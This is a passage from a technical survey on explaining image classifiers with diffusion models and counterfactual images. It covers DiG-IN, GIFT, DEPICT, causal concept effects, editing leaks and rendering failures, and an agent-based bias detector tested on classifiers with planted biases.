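Kazimi and colleagues say the explanation can only be as good as GPT-4's list, which may lack important concepts, especially in specialised fields. They add that the edits may be entangled, meaning that an edit also changes features it was not meant to change. They consider this particularly serious in medical imaging, where even a minor unintended change could matter.

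### Steering a diffusion model by the classifier

A system doesn't need a list if it uses the classifier to guide the changes. In *classifier-guided diffusion*, a program uses the classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model towards an image with a chosen effect on the classifier. The most direct way is to adjust the image after every denoising step, but unfinished images are full of noise, and an ordinary classifier is trained only on clean ones. Its gradient also tends to produce changes that people can't see. An earlier system, DVCE, therefore needed an additional classifier for each dataset, trained to be robust to small pixel changes.

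Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, score only the finished picture. They use a version of the denoising procedure that adds no randomness along the way, so the picture depends entirely on its inputs. These are the starting noise $z_T$, the prompt vectors $C_t$ for each of the $T$ steps, and the vectors $\varnothing_t$ for an empty prompt, which the model uses as a contrast to strengthen the effect of the real one. If $G$ stands for the whole process, the search is

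$$\min_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} L\big(G(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\big)$$

where $L$ is a loss computed from the target classifier. As in DiffExplainer, the gradient changes only the inputs. But DiffExplainer looked for one prompt vector that works with many noise patterns, whereas DiG-IN adjusts the noise too, along with separate vectors for every step. It has far more freedom to fit one picture to the classifier, and its result describes that picture rather than a prompt.

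The loss determines which question the search answers. To find where two classifiers $f$ and $g$ disagree about class $c$, Augustin and colleagues maximise

$$P_c^{f}(x) - P_c^{g}(x)$$

starting from an ordinary prompt with the class name. They compared an ImageNet classifier with CLIP, which picks the class name closest to the picture. The search found waffles that CLIP labels "waffle iron" and spoons on wooden tables that it labels "wooden spoon". It even found pictures of outer space that CLIP labels "space bar", the keyboard key.

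These mistakes might have occurred only with generated pictures, so Augustin and colleagues looked up real photographs of waffles, spoons on wooden tables and so on in a large public collection. CLIP made the same mistakes on those. They also found that it labels 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts "steel arch bridge". The evidence for the fault therefore comes from real photographs, and the generated pictures were used only to decide where to look.

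### Counterfactuals with a protected background

For a counterfactual image, the search begins with a photograph. A vision-language model called Open-Flamingo captions it, for instance "an image of a dog at the beach", and the program works back to noise and vectors that reproduce it. The program then replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption and regenerates the picture in a way that preserves its layout. Only then does it optimise the result $x'$ for the classifier:

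$$\max\; \log P_c(x') - w\,\big\lVert (1-m)\odot(x'-x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The mask $m$ comes from a separate segmentation model and is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the second term penalises changes to the background. The full loss also penalises background changes in Stable Diffusion's compressed version of the image.

Stable Diffusion draws much of the new cat before the classifier has any influence. Augustin and colleagues add a second stage, in which the classifier corrects this cat, because the first stage often yields images with low confidence and more changes than necessary. Pointed ears in the final image may be there because the classifier relies on them or because Stable Diffusion usually draws cats that way.

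The mask has an equally large effect on what the explanation can show. If a classifier identifies dog sleds by the snow, a counterfactual that must preserve the background can't reveal this by removing the snow. To examine single units (neurons) that earlier researchers had labelled spurious, Augustin and colleagues instead protect the object and let the background change. For "fiddler crab", maximising one unit added sand, and minimising it removed the sand. The crab stayed nearly the same both times, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed dramatically. In another test, they maximised a feature for "great white shark" in a photograph of a fireboat. The water's surface changed and the classifier labelled the image "great white shark", though the boat was still visible and no part of a shark had appeared.

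In these edits the classifier's gradient determines the change and Stable Diffusion renders it, but no model describes it in words, so people have to decide that the difference is sand, as with StylEx. In a user study, participants rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's counterfactuals realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's, and preferred DiG-IN's image in 59.5% of comparisons. Realism makes a change easier to recognise, but when several changes are visible, viewers can't use it to work out which one changed the classifier's output.

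### GIFT: naming the change after it happens

Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, address this by collecting many counterfactual images and looking for a pattern. The process runs in the opposite direction to DiffEx, with images first and concepts afterwards:

1. A counterfactual method changes each of several images until the classifier's decision flips. For faces this is ACE, which uses a diffusion model. For driving scenes and simple geometric scenes it is OCTET, which uses a GAN that can add, move and remove objects.
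2. A vision-language model compares each image with its counterfactual and describes the differences.
3. A language model reads all the descriptions and proposes general rules, such as "class 1 contains a red object".
4. Two filters test each rule, the second by editing images.

One flipped image has many possible explanations. If a red metal ball turns brown and the output changes from 1 to 0, the classifier could be detecting red objects, red metal objects or brown objects. Each further pair rules out some possibilities, so the language model receives the whole collection, along with the direction of every flip. The classes are labelled only 0 and 1, so the model has less opportunity than the one that writes DEXTER's reports to rely on what it already knows about a class, though it can still infer the subject from a description full of traffic lights.

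Zablocki and colleagues describe counterfactual images as faithful by nature, because the search uses the classifier and the output does flip. This is true of the change as a whole, but not necessarily of each part. A counterfactual driving scene may contain an extra bus, a brighter building and a smaller car when only one of these changes was needed to flip the output. The captioner's description may leave out that change.

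The captioner can also limit the rules GIFT finds. For the geometric scenes, Zablocki and colleagues used CLIP4IDC, a model trained specifically to describe changes in such scenes. It can't describe changes of shape or size, so they tested only classifiers whose rules involve colour and material. For faces and street scenes, they used Pixtral-12B, a general vision-language model, and gave it one hand-written description as an example. Pixtral has no such fixed limit on what it can describe, but its descriptions are noisier.

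### How GIFT tests a rule

The first filter looks for a correlation in unedited images. Another vision-language model answers whether the concept $c$ is present in each image, and the program compares the answers with the classifier's outputs $y$:

$$\text{DI}(c,y) = \frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}$$

The entropy $H(c)$ measures how uncertain the concept's presence is, and the mutual information $I(c;y)$ measures how much knowing the output reduces that uncertainty. Suppose a concept appears in 80 of 100 images in class 1 and in 20 of 100 in class 0. Then $H(c)$ is 1 bit, $I(c;y)$ is about 0.28 bits, and the score is 28%. This filter takes little compute because it doesn't require editing images, but a concept that has no effect on the output can pass it by often appearing alongside one that does.

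The second filter intervenes. An editor adds the concept to every image that lacks it and removes it from every image that has it. With $M(x)$ as the classifier's output, 0 or 1, the effect on one image is

$$\text{ICE}(x) = \begin{cases} M(x^{+c}) - M(x) & \text{if } c \text{ was absent} \\ M(x) - M(x^{-c}) & \text{if } c \text{ was present} \end{cases}$$

and the *causal concept effect* is the size of the average:

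$$\text{CaCE}(c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\,\Big|\sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \text{ICE}(x)\Big|$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of test images. Unlike DiffEx's influence score, this formula averages first and drops the sign afterwards, so random flips in both directions tend to cancel. The price is that a concept with opposite effects in two kinds of image can receive a score near zero.

The two filters can disagree considerably. For a classifier of perceived age, Zablocki and colleagues found correlation scores of 29.9% for a receding hairline and 16.5% for glasses, but causal effects of 6.5% and 10.5%. The hairline may accompany other signs of age that affect the classifier more. The editor may also be better at adding glasses than at moving a hairline, which would lower the hairline's causal score for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

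An invented example shows how much the measured causal effect can depend on the editor. A classifier detects red metal objects, and the rule under test is "red object". Of 200 test images, 100 contain red metal objects, 40 contain red rubber objects, and 60 contain nothing red. Removing everything red flips the classifier's output on the 100 metal images but on none of the 40 rubber ones. Adding a red object to the other 60 flips the output only if the object looks metallic. The causal effect is therefore $160/200 = 80\%$ if the editor always draws metal and $100/200 = 50\%$ if it always draws rubber. The 30-point difference comes only from what the editor draws when the instruction doesn't specify a material.

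A higher score can identify the more exact rule, but only if someone tests that rule. Zablocki and colleagues therefore let users combine partial rules and run the second filter again. For one such classifier, the language model proposed only "red object" and "metal object", and combining them gave the correct rule. They later added a second measure, which estimates how likely the concept is to be both necessary and sufficient for the class.

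GIFT gets some protection from using different models for different steps. The counterfactual method and the classifier produce the changes, the captioner and the language model choose the concepts, and separate editors based on Stable Diffusion make the test images. A side effect peculiar to the counterfactual generator is unlikely to pass the test unless the editor reproduces it. But the two may produce the same side effects if they learned from similar photographs, and Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the edit leaves other concepts mostly unchanged.

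### DEPICT: shuffling concepts between captions

*DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) adapts *permutation importance*, a standard method for classifiers that work on tables of data, instead of editing photographs. Permutation importance tests whether a classifier depends on a column, such as a patient's age, by shuffling that column's values among the rows, leaving everything else in place, and measuring how much the accuracy falls.

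Nobody can shuffle couches among photographs, but it is easy to shuffle the word "couch" among captions. DEPICT starts with images whose contents people have already listed. If $c_i$ is the list of concepts for image $i$, a diffusion model $g$ first generates a new image from each unchanged caption. It then generates another set after the program has shuffled concept $j$ between captions. With $\mathcal{L}$ as a measure of performance, $y_i$ as the correct label and $f$ as the classifier, the importance of the concept is

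$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f(g(c_i))\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, f(g(c_i^{\,j}))\big)$$

averaged over many shuffles. People choose the concepts through their annotations, and a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on each dataset renders them.

Both terms use generated images. A general flaw in the generator, such as a lack of fine texture, therefore affects both sets and doesn't count as an effect of the concept. DiffEx compares an edited photograph with an untouched one, so it lacks this protection. The disadvantage of using generated images for both terms is that only the listed concepts carry over from the original photograph, and the generator redraws everything else.

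The formula can also miss dependence, because it measures lost accuracy. Suppose a classifier of homes responds to televisions, but televisions in the test set are as common elsewhere as in homes and are unrelated to what else is in the image. Shuffling the televisions will leave the average accuracy unchanged, so their importance will be zero even though individual decisions depend on them.

Jabbour and colleagues state three assumptions: the captions contain the relevant concepts, the classifier performs about as well on generated images as on real ones, and shuffling one concept leaves the others unchanged. To check the last two, they compare the classifier's performance on real and generated images, and they train a separate *concept classifier* to detect which concepts each generated image contains. After a shuffle, the concept classifier's predictions should match the original list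 of concepts for every concept except the shuffled one.

Jabbour and colleagues tested DEPICT on classifiers that first predict a set of concepts and then add up the predictions with known weights, so they knew each concept's true importance. The table gives the correlation between that importance and the scores from DEPICT and two older methods, LIME and Grad-CAM. The older methods highlight regions of an image, which the researchers converted into scores by measuring how much the regions overlapped each object.

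| Classifiers | DEPICT | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classifiers of coloured shapes | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 15 scene classifiers, each built to rely on one object | 0.73 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 6 scene classifiers with ordinary training | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

DEPICT's advantage is clear in the first two rows. In the last row, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.66, which is compatible with no correlation. Only three of these six classifiers passed the check on generated images. The conditions were otherwise favourable, because the scene classifiers could use only 15 concepts and DEPICT shuffled all of them, whereas an ordinary classifier can depend on things that no annotator has listed.

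Jabbour and colleagues also tried chest X-rays, where a complete list isn't possible. They trained three pneumonia classifiers, each on data in which the diagnosis always coincided with the patient's age group, body mass index (BMI) or sex. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance level. On generated images, shuffling the relevant property reduced AUROC from 0.85 to 0.59 for age, from 0.97 to 0.70 for BMI, and from 1.00 to 0.53 for sex.

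However, according to the concept classifier, these shuffles also changed signs of disease such as lung opacity and lung lesions. Part of the drop may come from those signs, so Jabbour and colleagues advise caution. Their captions also included the full radiology report, which helped the diffusion model generate convincing X-rays but could interfere with the shuffle. If a report mentions the patient's original age, it conflicts with the shuffled age, and the generated X-ray may match either one.

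## What can be inferred from a generated image

A classifier's score for a generated chest X-ray is certain, because anyone who runs the same weights on the same file gets the same number. Conclusions about age, sex or some other concept drawn from a set of scores are less certain, because they depend on how often the generator shows the property, what else changes along with it, and whether the property appears in the image at all.

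### Images the classifier has accepted

DEXTER's written reports draw only on images that the classifier accepted. The make-up of such a set depends on the generator as well as the classifier. If $p_G(x)$ is the probability that the generator produces image $x$, and $a(x)$ is the probability that the classifier accepts it, the accepted images follow the distribution

$$p(x \mid \text{accepted}) \propto p_G(x)\, a(x)$$

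The same product applies to groups of images. Suppose a generator draws 80 men's faces and 20 women's, and the classifier accepts 30% of the men and 90% of the women, which leaves 24 men and 18 women. The classifier is three times as likely to accept a picture of a woman, but a language model given captions of the 42 accepted pictures may report that it associates the class with men, because most of the captions describe men.

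Men outnumber women by 4 to 1 among the generated faces, but their acceptance rate is a third of the women's, so they outnumber women by only 4 to 3 among the accepted faces. Only the factor of one third comes from the classifier. To measure it, a pipeline has to count the rejected images too and compare the two groups' acceptance rates. This requires no additional images, since the rejects have already been generated and scored.

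*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) concedes that its own method, which builds on a large diffusion model, may pass that model's social biases on to the explanations and so mislead. The usual way of making a diffusion model follow its prompt can increase the imbalance. This technique, *classifier-free guidance*, compares the model's noise estimate with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, describe its result as sampling from

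$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^{\omega}$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $\omega$ the strength of the guidance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that men and women are equally common without a prompt, and that the model treats the prompt as twice as likely for a picture of a man. At $\omega = 1$, 67% of the pictures show men. At $\omega = 3$ the factor of two becomes a factor of eight, and the share rises to 89%. A generator can therefore show a stronger association than the photographs it learned from.

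Comparing acceptance rates removes the effect of these proportions, but the groups may differ in other ways. If the generated women mostly wear white coats and the men mostly wear suits, the classifier may be responding to the coats.

### The effect of changing one concept

To separate the woman from the coat, somebody has to change one and keep the other. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this idea into the measure that GIFT later used to test its rules. For a concept $C_0$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), a classifier $f$ and a process $g$ that produces the image $I$,

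$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\big]$$

The symbol *do*, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means setting the concept to a value regardless of what usually accompanies it. Without *do*, the formula only compares pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that don't.

Goyal and colleagues showed that comparing a network's outputs for images with and without a feature can give a very different result from the feature's true effect. They trained a network to tell pictures of a single horizontal bar from pictures of a vertical one. They could recolour any bar exactly, so they knew the true effect of colour. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, the network ignored colour and the true effect was 0.00, but this comparison gave 0.21. TCAV, an earlier method that relates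 concepts to a network's internal features, gave 0.76. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the network did use colour. The true effect was 0.58, but both other measures gave 1.00.

The subscript $g$ matters because the effect depends on the process that generates the images. A car may appear in a street scene because it was there in real life, because one fixed picture of a car was pasted in, or because a text-to-image editor added it. The definition also assumes that the process can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for concepts that exclude each other, and that a learned generator may draw cars when asked for bicycles.

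An average effect of 0.10 can also hide different patterns, since it may mean that every score rises a little, or that one image in ten changes class and the rest do not change. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, use two probabilities instead. *Sufficiency* is how often the classifier would accept a rejected image that lacks the attribute if the attribute were added. *Necessity* is how often it would reject an accepted image that has the attribute if the attribute were removed. Both still depend on the edits actually changing the intended attribute.

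### What leaks in with an edit

Suppose an editor adds glasses to photographs of faces, and a classifier scores each face for "professor". In this invented example the glasses alone raise the score by $\tau = 0.05$. In 40% of the edits, however, the editor also makes the person look older, which raises the score by another 0.30. If $r$ is the rate at which ageing leaks in, $\lambda$ is its effect, and the two effects simply add up, the measured effect is

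$$\tau + r\lambda = 0.05 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.17$$

Ageing accounts for more than two thirds of the measured effect. Editing another thousand photographs would make the estimate of 0.17 more precise, but no closer to the 0.05 that glasses alone contribute. Ageing can even reverse the sign of the measured effect. If looking older lowered the score by 0.30, the measured effect would be −0.07, and glasses would appear to be evidence against the class. Someone who noticed the ageing could get 0.05 by averaging only the edits without it, provided that the edits with and without ageing involve similar faces.

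One source of leaks is the guidance itself. Xia and colleagues study generators that receive a list of attributes, such as a patient's sex, race and disease status. An edit changes one entry, but a single value of $\omega$ strengthens the whole list, so attributes that should have stayed the same become more pronounced. They call this *attribute amplification*, and attribute it to the guidance rather than merely to faulty data. Their remedy gives each group of attributes $m$ its own weight:

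$$p^{\omega}(x \mid a) \propto p(x) \prod_m p(a^{(m)} \mid x)^{\omega_m}$$

This method reportedly causes fewer unintended changes, but it requires labelled attributes and a decision in advance about which should change. Its formula also assumes that the groups of attributes are independent of one another given the image. An image editor that takes a text instruction such as "add glasses" has no list of attributes to divide into groups.

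It can be hard to tell from an edited picture whether a change comes from the classifier or from the diffusion model. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows faces changed from "young" to "old" by ACE, the method GIFT uses for faces. Some of the women acquired dark patches on their chins. The paper attributes the patches to the link between beards and age among the men in the data, and presents a method that avoids them. But ACE follows the target classifier's gradient, so the patches may reflect what the classifier learned. If it learned to treat a dark chin as a sign of age, the patches correctly reveal a spurious feature, and removing them would make the explanation tidier but less faithful. If the diffusion model supplied the patches, they are a leak. Painting similar patches onto untouched photographs and running the classifier on them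 would help to decide between the two.

### Which accompanying changes belong to the concept

Some of the changes that accompany an edit are part of the concept being edited. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) give the example that making a person older should also make grey hair more likely, but dyeing the hair grey should not change the person's age. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) calls an edit "causal" if it passes the change on to related attributes in this way. Alipour and colleagues consider it an advantage of their method that other attributes change along with the intended one, because the results look more realistic.

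A *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each property to the properties it influences, shows which changes to expect. An edit should change only the edited property and those downstream of it. The sum $\tau + r\lambda$ can then be read as a total or as separate parts. If the edit is "older" and the accompanying change is grey hair, 0.17 is the total effect of age, and 0.05 is the effect when the hair stays the same. Someone who suspects that the classifier disadvantages old people needs the total, while a developer who wants to know which feature to repair needs the separate parts. If the accompanying change is gender, which was only correlated with age in the photographs, neither figure should include its effect.

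*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) argued early on that explanations should start from a causal model of the data, but photographs and labels alone can't supply one. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, proved that they almost never determine what an image would look like if one property were different. Even a correct causal graph doesn't make the answer unique. In their example 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. How likely is it that a young man without grey hair would have it if he were old? Three mechanisms produce exactly the same photographs and labels:

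| How hair colour comes about | Probability of grey hair |
|---|---|
| Old age determines hair colour afresh, whatever it was in youth | 0.40 |
| Anyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old | 0.25 |
| Hair colour depends on a hidden cause of age, so changing age itself has no effect | 0.00 |

The first two mechanisms even share a causal graph, in which age influences hair. Given that graph, the observed proportions only narrow the answer to between 0.25 and 0.50. Pan and Bareinboim therefore accept a weaker guarantee. The user lists the properties that matter, and the method looks for a generator whose behaviour on those properties stays within such bounds. For some properties, the bounds allow only one value. In the same example, a man who becomes older remains a man with probability 1.

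This theorem applies when an explanation makes a claim about the person pictured, such as "he would have received a lower score at seventy". It does not prevent us from explaining how the classifier responds to an image because, as Goyal and colleagues stress, the path from image to output is fully known, unlike the path from the world to the image. We can establish that the classifier responds to grey hair without knowing how a particular man would have aged.

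The word "counterfactual" is used for two kinds of image. Dash and colleagues distinguish images that make the smallest change needed to alter a classifier's output from images that show the same scene with one attribute different. They question whether the first kind should be called counterfactual if it ignores causal structure. ACE produces the first kind, while the causal concept effect needs the second.

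### Concepts that the generator fails to draw

Suppose next that an edit leaks nothing but often fails. The generator renders the concept correctly with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves it out entirely. The average effect then shrinks from $\tau$ to $q\tau$.

A smaller effect is harder to distinguish from chance. If a pipeline compares two separate sets of $n$ images, and the scores within each set have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the measured effect to be twice as large as its standard error, the pipeline needs

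$$n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{q^2\tau^2}$$

images per set. The table uses invented values of $\tau = 0.20$ and $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Share rendered correctly ($q$) | Measured effect | Images needed per set |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 5,000 |
| 0% | 0.00 | No number is enough |

The growth with $1/q^2$ assumes that failed pictures vary as much as successful ones. If an editor works on real photographs and returns them unchanged whenever it fails, each failure contributes a difference of exactly zero, and the number of photographs needed grows roughly with $1/q$. At $q = 10\%$, the pipeline then needs about ten times as many photographs rather than a hundred times as many. Editors built on Stable Diffusion compress and expand the photograph, which tends to alter it slightly even when the intended change fails, so actual cases probably fall between $1/q$ and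 $1/q^2$.

Failed renderings can also reverse a ranking of concepts. For example, a concept with a true effect of 0.30 that the editor renders in 30% of attempts would have a measured effect of 0.09. A concept with a true effect of 0.12 that it renders in 90% of attempts would have a measured effect of about 0.11, and so would rank higher despite being weaker. Dividing each measured effect by the concept's rendering rate $q$ would restore the order, but only if $q$ is known and failures are equally common in all kinds of photograph.

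Nothing can be restored when $q$ is zero, because a classifier that ignores the concept and one that depends on it entirely produce the same data. The ordinary GAN in the StylEx comparison had learned to generate only healthy eyes, so $q$ was zero for signs of retinal disease. Real photographs have a similar limit. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues resample photographs to break the link between two properties that usually occur together (*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, 2023). This works only if every combination of the properties occurs at least occasionally in the data.

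Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. The first treats the class label as the concept, which should have a large effect. For a classifier of coloured digits, they measured an effect of 0.152, where a perfect result would be close to 0.2. The second uses a meaningless marker assigned at random, which should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. They caution that passing both checks doesn't make an estimate correct, although failing one suggests that it is substantially wrong. The first check would expose a generator that can't draw the class, but a generator could pass it and still be unable to draw the concept being studied.

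### Checking a claim with the tools that produced it

A natural response to a doubtful result is to repeat the test. Suppose both rounds use the same generator, which adds a constant error $b$ to the true effect, while chance adds $\varepsilon_1$ to the first result and $\varepsilon_2$ to the second:

$$M_1 = \tau + b + \varepsilon_1, \qquad M_2 = \tau + b + \varepsilon_2, \qquad M_1 - M_2 = \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$$

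The shared error $b$ cancels when one result is subtracted from another, so close agreement between results does not show how large $b$ is. Averaging the results reduces the chance errors but not $b$. In the invented glasses example, $b$ is 0.12, and every repetition would give an effect of about 0.17.

A second editor can help reveal errors. If it added ageing to only 10% of the photographs, the measured effect would be $0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.08$. The difference between 0.17 and 0.08 would show that at least one editor is wrong, though not which. But if the second editor also aged 40% of the faces, both would give 0.17 and the comparison would miss the error. GIFT's separate editors carry the same risk.

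Results from Goyal and colleagues show why agreement between generators is weaker evidence than a known answer. One version of their method uses a generator to recreate an image with the concept changed, then compares the classifier's scores. They tested it on a classifier of bathrooms and shower rooms, with an object pasted into some of the photographs. In the most biased setting, the true effect of the object was 0.694, but the method's estimate was 0.345. In one of the settings with coloured bars, its estimate was 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. No true value was available for the effect of blond hair in photographs of celebrities, so the researchers used an estimate from another generator, StarGAN, as a stand-in. The same version's estimate was 0.513, close to StarGAN's 0.523.

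The close match may mean that hair colour is easier to edit than a pasted object, or that both generators underestimate the effect. A second version of the method, which generates both pictures of each pair from scratch, came much closer to the truth in the controlled tests, with 0.651 for the pasted object and 0.44 for the bars. For blond hair it gave 0.585, higher than either of the other estimates for hair.

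Automatic checks of whether an edit succeeded have the same problem. Monteiro and colleagues use a trained model for these checks and warn that it may rely on shortcuts when properties occur together in its training data. If nearly everyone with glasses in the training photographs is old, the model may learn to treat wrinkles as evidence of glasses. It would then pass an edit that aged the face without adding glasses, so the estimate of $q$ would be too high for edits that leak.

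### The case for an image prior

All of these errors come from the generator. The main obstacle to explaining a classifier without one is that the search can produce unrecognisable images, as Nguyen and colleagues' search did when it had no *image prior*, a built-in preference for natural-looking pictures.

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) measured how much a prior contributes to the search for counterfactual images. Their method uses a diffusion model as the prior, to filter out changes that would make the picture look unnatural. On simple synthetic images of a square against a background, all of the searches changed the classifier's output with the diffusion model, but only 48.5% did without it.

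They also trained a second classifier to imitate the first from different starting weights, and measured what share of the successful counterfactuals changed its output too. The share was 96.1% with the diffusion model and 41.4% without it, so more than half of the successful counterfactuals made without the diffusion model apparently depended on peculiarities of the first classifier's weights.

A prior is also useful because it restricts the search to inputs that people care about. A hospital's classifier, for example, will receive X-rays, so a radiologist who wants to know which patients it will misjudge learns little from a pattern of noise that changes the diagnosis. Such a pattern would, however, interest an attacker.

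The restriction to natural pictures is only as reliable as the generator that produces them. *Clarity* (2022) warns that a poorly trained generator can introduce biases, and that a malicious user could train a biased one. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (2021) also predicts that biased training data will produce biased counterfactuals. In its experiments, however, the method still found informative explanations for images unlike those its generator was trained on, so a mismatch doesn't always make the explanations useless.

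A prior is not enough by itself either. Bender and colleagues point out that classifiers also have misleading local quirks among natural-looking pictures. They tested two earlier methods, DiME and FastDiME, on the synthetic squares with the same kind of diffusion model. Only 28.4% of DiME's successful counterfactuals and 36.7% of FastDiME's also changed the imitation's output.

Researchers disagree about how closely the generator should be tied to the classifier. Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *GLANCE*, object that generators trained from scratch give explanations "more faithful to the given dataset than to the trained classifier". They train their generator to rebuild images from the target classifier's internal features, so that it depicts what the classifier has picked up. Every new classifier then needs a new generator, as with StylEx. Alipour and colleagues instead accept a ready-made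 generator trained on any dataset, which avoids training one for each classifier but makes it more likely that some relevant concept has a $q$ near zero.

In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) leave out the classifier. Their system learns which features distinguish two sets of medical images, such as those of patients and healthy people, and makes counterfactual images by swapping only those features. They consider it an advantage that a classifier's reliance on shortcuts has less influence on the result. This is an advantage for studying the disease, but the images would not explain a classifier, because they would look the same whatever the classifier had learned.

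### Published criteria for a good counterfactual

Monteiro and colleagues use Pearl's theory to derive three tests for an image editor. Let $f(x, a, a^{*})$ be image $x$ after the editor changes its attributes from $a$ to $a^{*}$.

- *Composition:* an edit that changes nothing should return the original, so $f(x,a,a) = x$.
- *Reversibility:* making a change and undoing it should also return the original, so $f(f(x,a,a^{*}),a^{*},a) = x$. This applies only if each picture has a single correct counterfactual.
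- *Effectiveness:* the edited picture should show the new attributes $a^{*}$.

*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter version of the first test, which checks whether making several edits one after another gives the same picture as making them all at once. But an editor that returns every photograph unchanged would score perfectly on composition and reversibility, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out. Such an editor has a $q$ of zero, and only the effectiveness test, the one that usually depends on a trained checker, can detect it.

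These tests don't involve the target classifier, so an editor can pass all of them and still produce images that explain nothing about it. Bender and colleagues instead judge the explanation itself, using three requirements that Swartout and Moore set out for expert systems in 1993. *Fidelity* requires a plausible change to which the classifier responds robustly, and the imitation classifier provides one test of this. *Understandability* requires that only a few meaningful properties change. *Sufficiency* requires several different counterfactuals per image, since a classifier may depend on more than one feature. They consider image quality less important than these requirements, and would prefer a poor image that shows the right feature to a beautiful one that doesn't.

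The imitation test involves a choice about what counts as an explanation. If the target classifier responds to a peculiarity of its weights, a counterfactual that exploits this peculiarity describes the classifier accurately, but it scores lower on the test because another network doesn't share that peculiarity.

Bender and colleagues add a practical measure, the share of a classifier's errors that disappears after retraining guided by the counterfactuals. On the synthetic squares, their method removed 93.4% of the errors with the diffusion model and 32.8% without it. A simulated user with perfect knowledge of the images interpreted the counterfactuals in this experiment, so the method might remove fewer errors with a human user.

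## Tests on classifiers with a known bias

Researchers can test an explanation pipeline by planting a bias in a classifier, running the pipeline without revealing the bias, and comparing the explanation with the bias they planted. They can program the bias as an explicit rule, or train a classifier on skewed data so that it will probably learn the bias. An explicit rule leaves little doubt about what the explanation should say, but a trained classifier is more like the classifiers people need explained.

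### An agent that tests its own conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called SAIA on 130 models with planted biases. SAIA is an *agent*, a language model that writes and runs code, reads the results and chooses the next step. Its predecessor MAIA, described in MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, also formed hypotheses about a vision model and refined them through experiments, but did not test its final answer.

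SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic that accepts images and text. It needs only the classifier's scores, not its weights. Given a concept such as "vase", it works as follows:

1. The agent retrieves the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores and lists features that might explain them.
2. It generates images or edits existing ones to test each hypothesis, for instance by changing the colour of a suit.
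3. It reads the scores, revises its list and runs more experiments until it reaches a conclusion.
4. A separate language model turns the conclusion into 20 prompts. Ten describe the object with the suspected attribute, and ten describe it without.
5. An image generator draws the 20 pictures, and the classifier scores them.
6. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the agent stops. Otherwise it looks for what the high-scoring pictures have in common and begins a new round.

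In one run, the agent first concluded that a teddy-bear detector gave higher scores to bears in educational settings. Some of the new pictures contradicted this, and those showing a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so the agent narrowed its hypothesis. Li and colleagues allow up to ten rounds, but most runs stop after two to four. Ten rounds cost about three dollars.

### Models assembled from two detectors

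None of the 130 models learned its bias. Each combines an object detector, Grounding DINO, with a second model that checks for an attribute. If $O(x)$ is the detector's score for image $x$, the combined score is

$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a low random number} & \text{if the object is absent} \\ O(x) & \text{if the object and the attribute are present} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if only the object is present} \end{cases}$$

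Li and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a factor that multiplies the score, but also state that higher values mean a stronger dependence. The formula above follows the second statement. Suppose a bird detector that depends on beaches gives a bird on a beach a score of 0.8. Away from the beach, the same bird gets 0.40 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.08 at $\alpha = 0.9$, the two settings used in the tests.

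The 18 kinds of dependence are five colours, two materials, six settings, two genders, two age groups, and the object's state, such as an open umbrella or a vase with flowers. For most, the second model is SigLIP, a vision-language model that compares the image with a phrase such as "a red bus". For age and gender, it is a network trained on FairFace, a collection of over 100,000 face photographs balanced across seven demographic groups.

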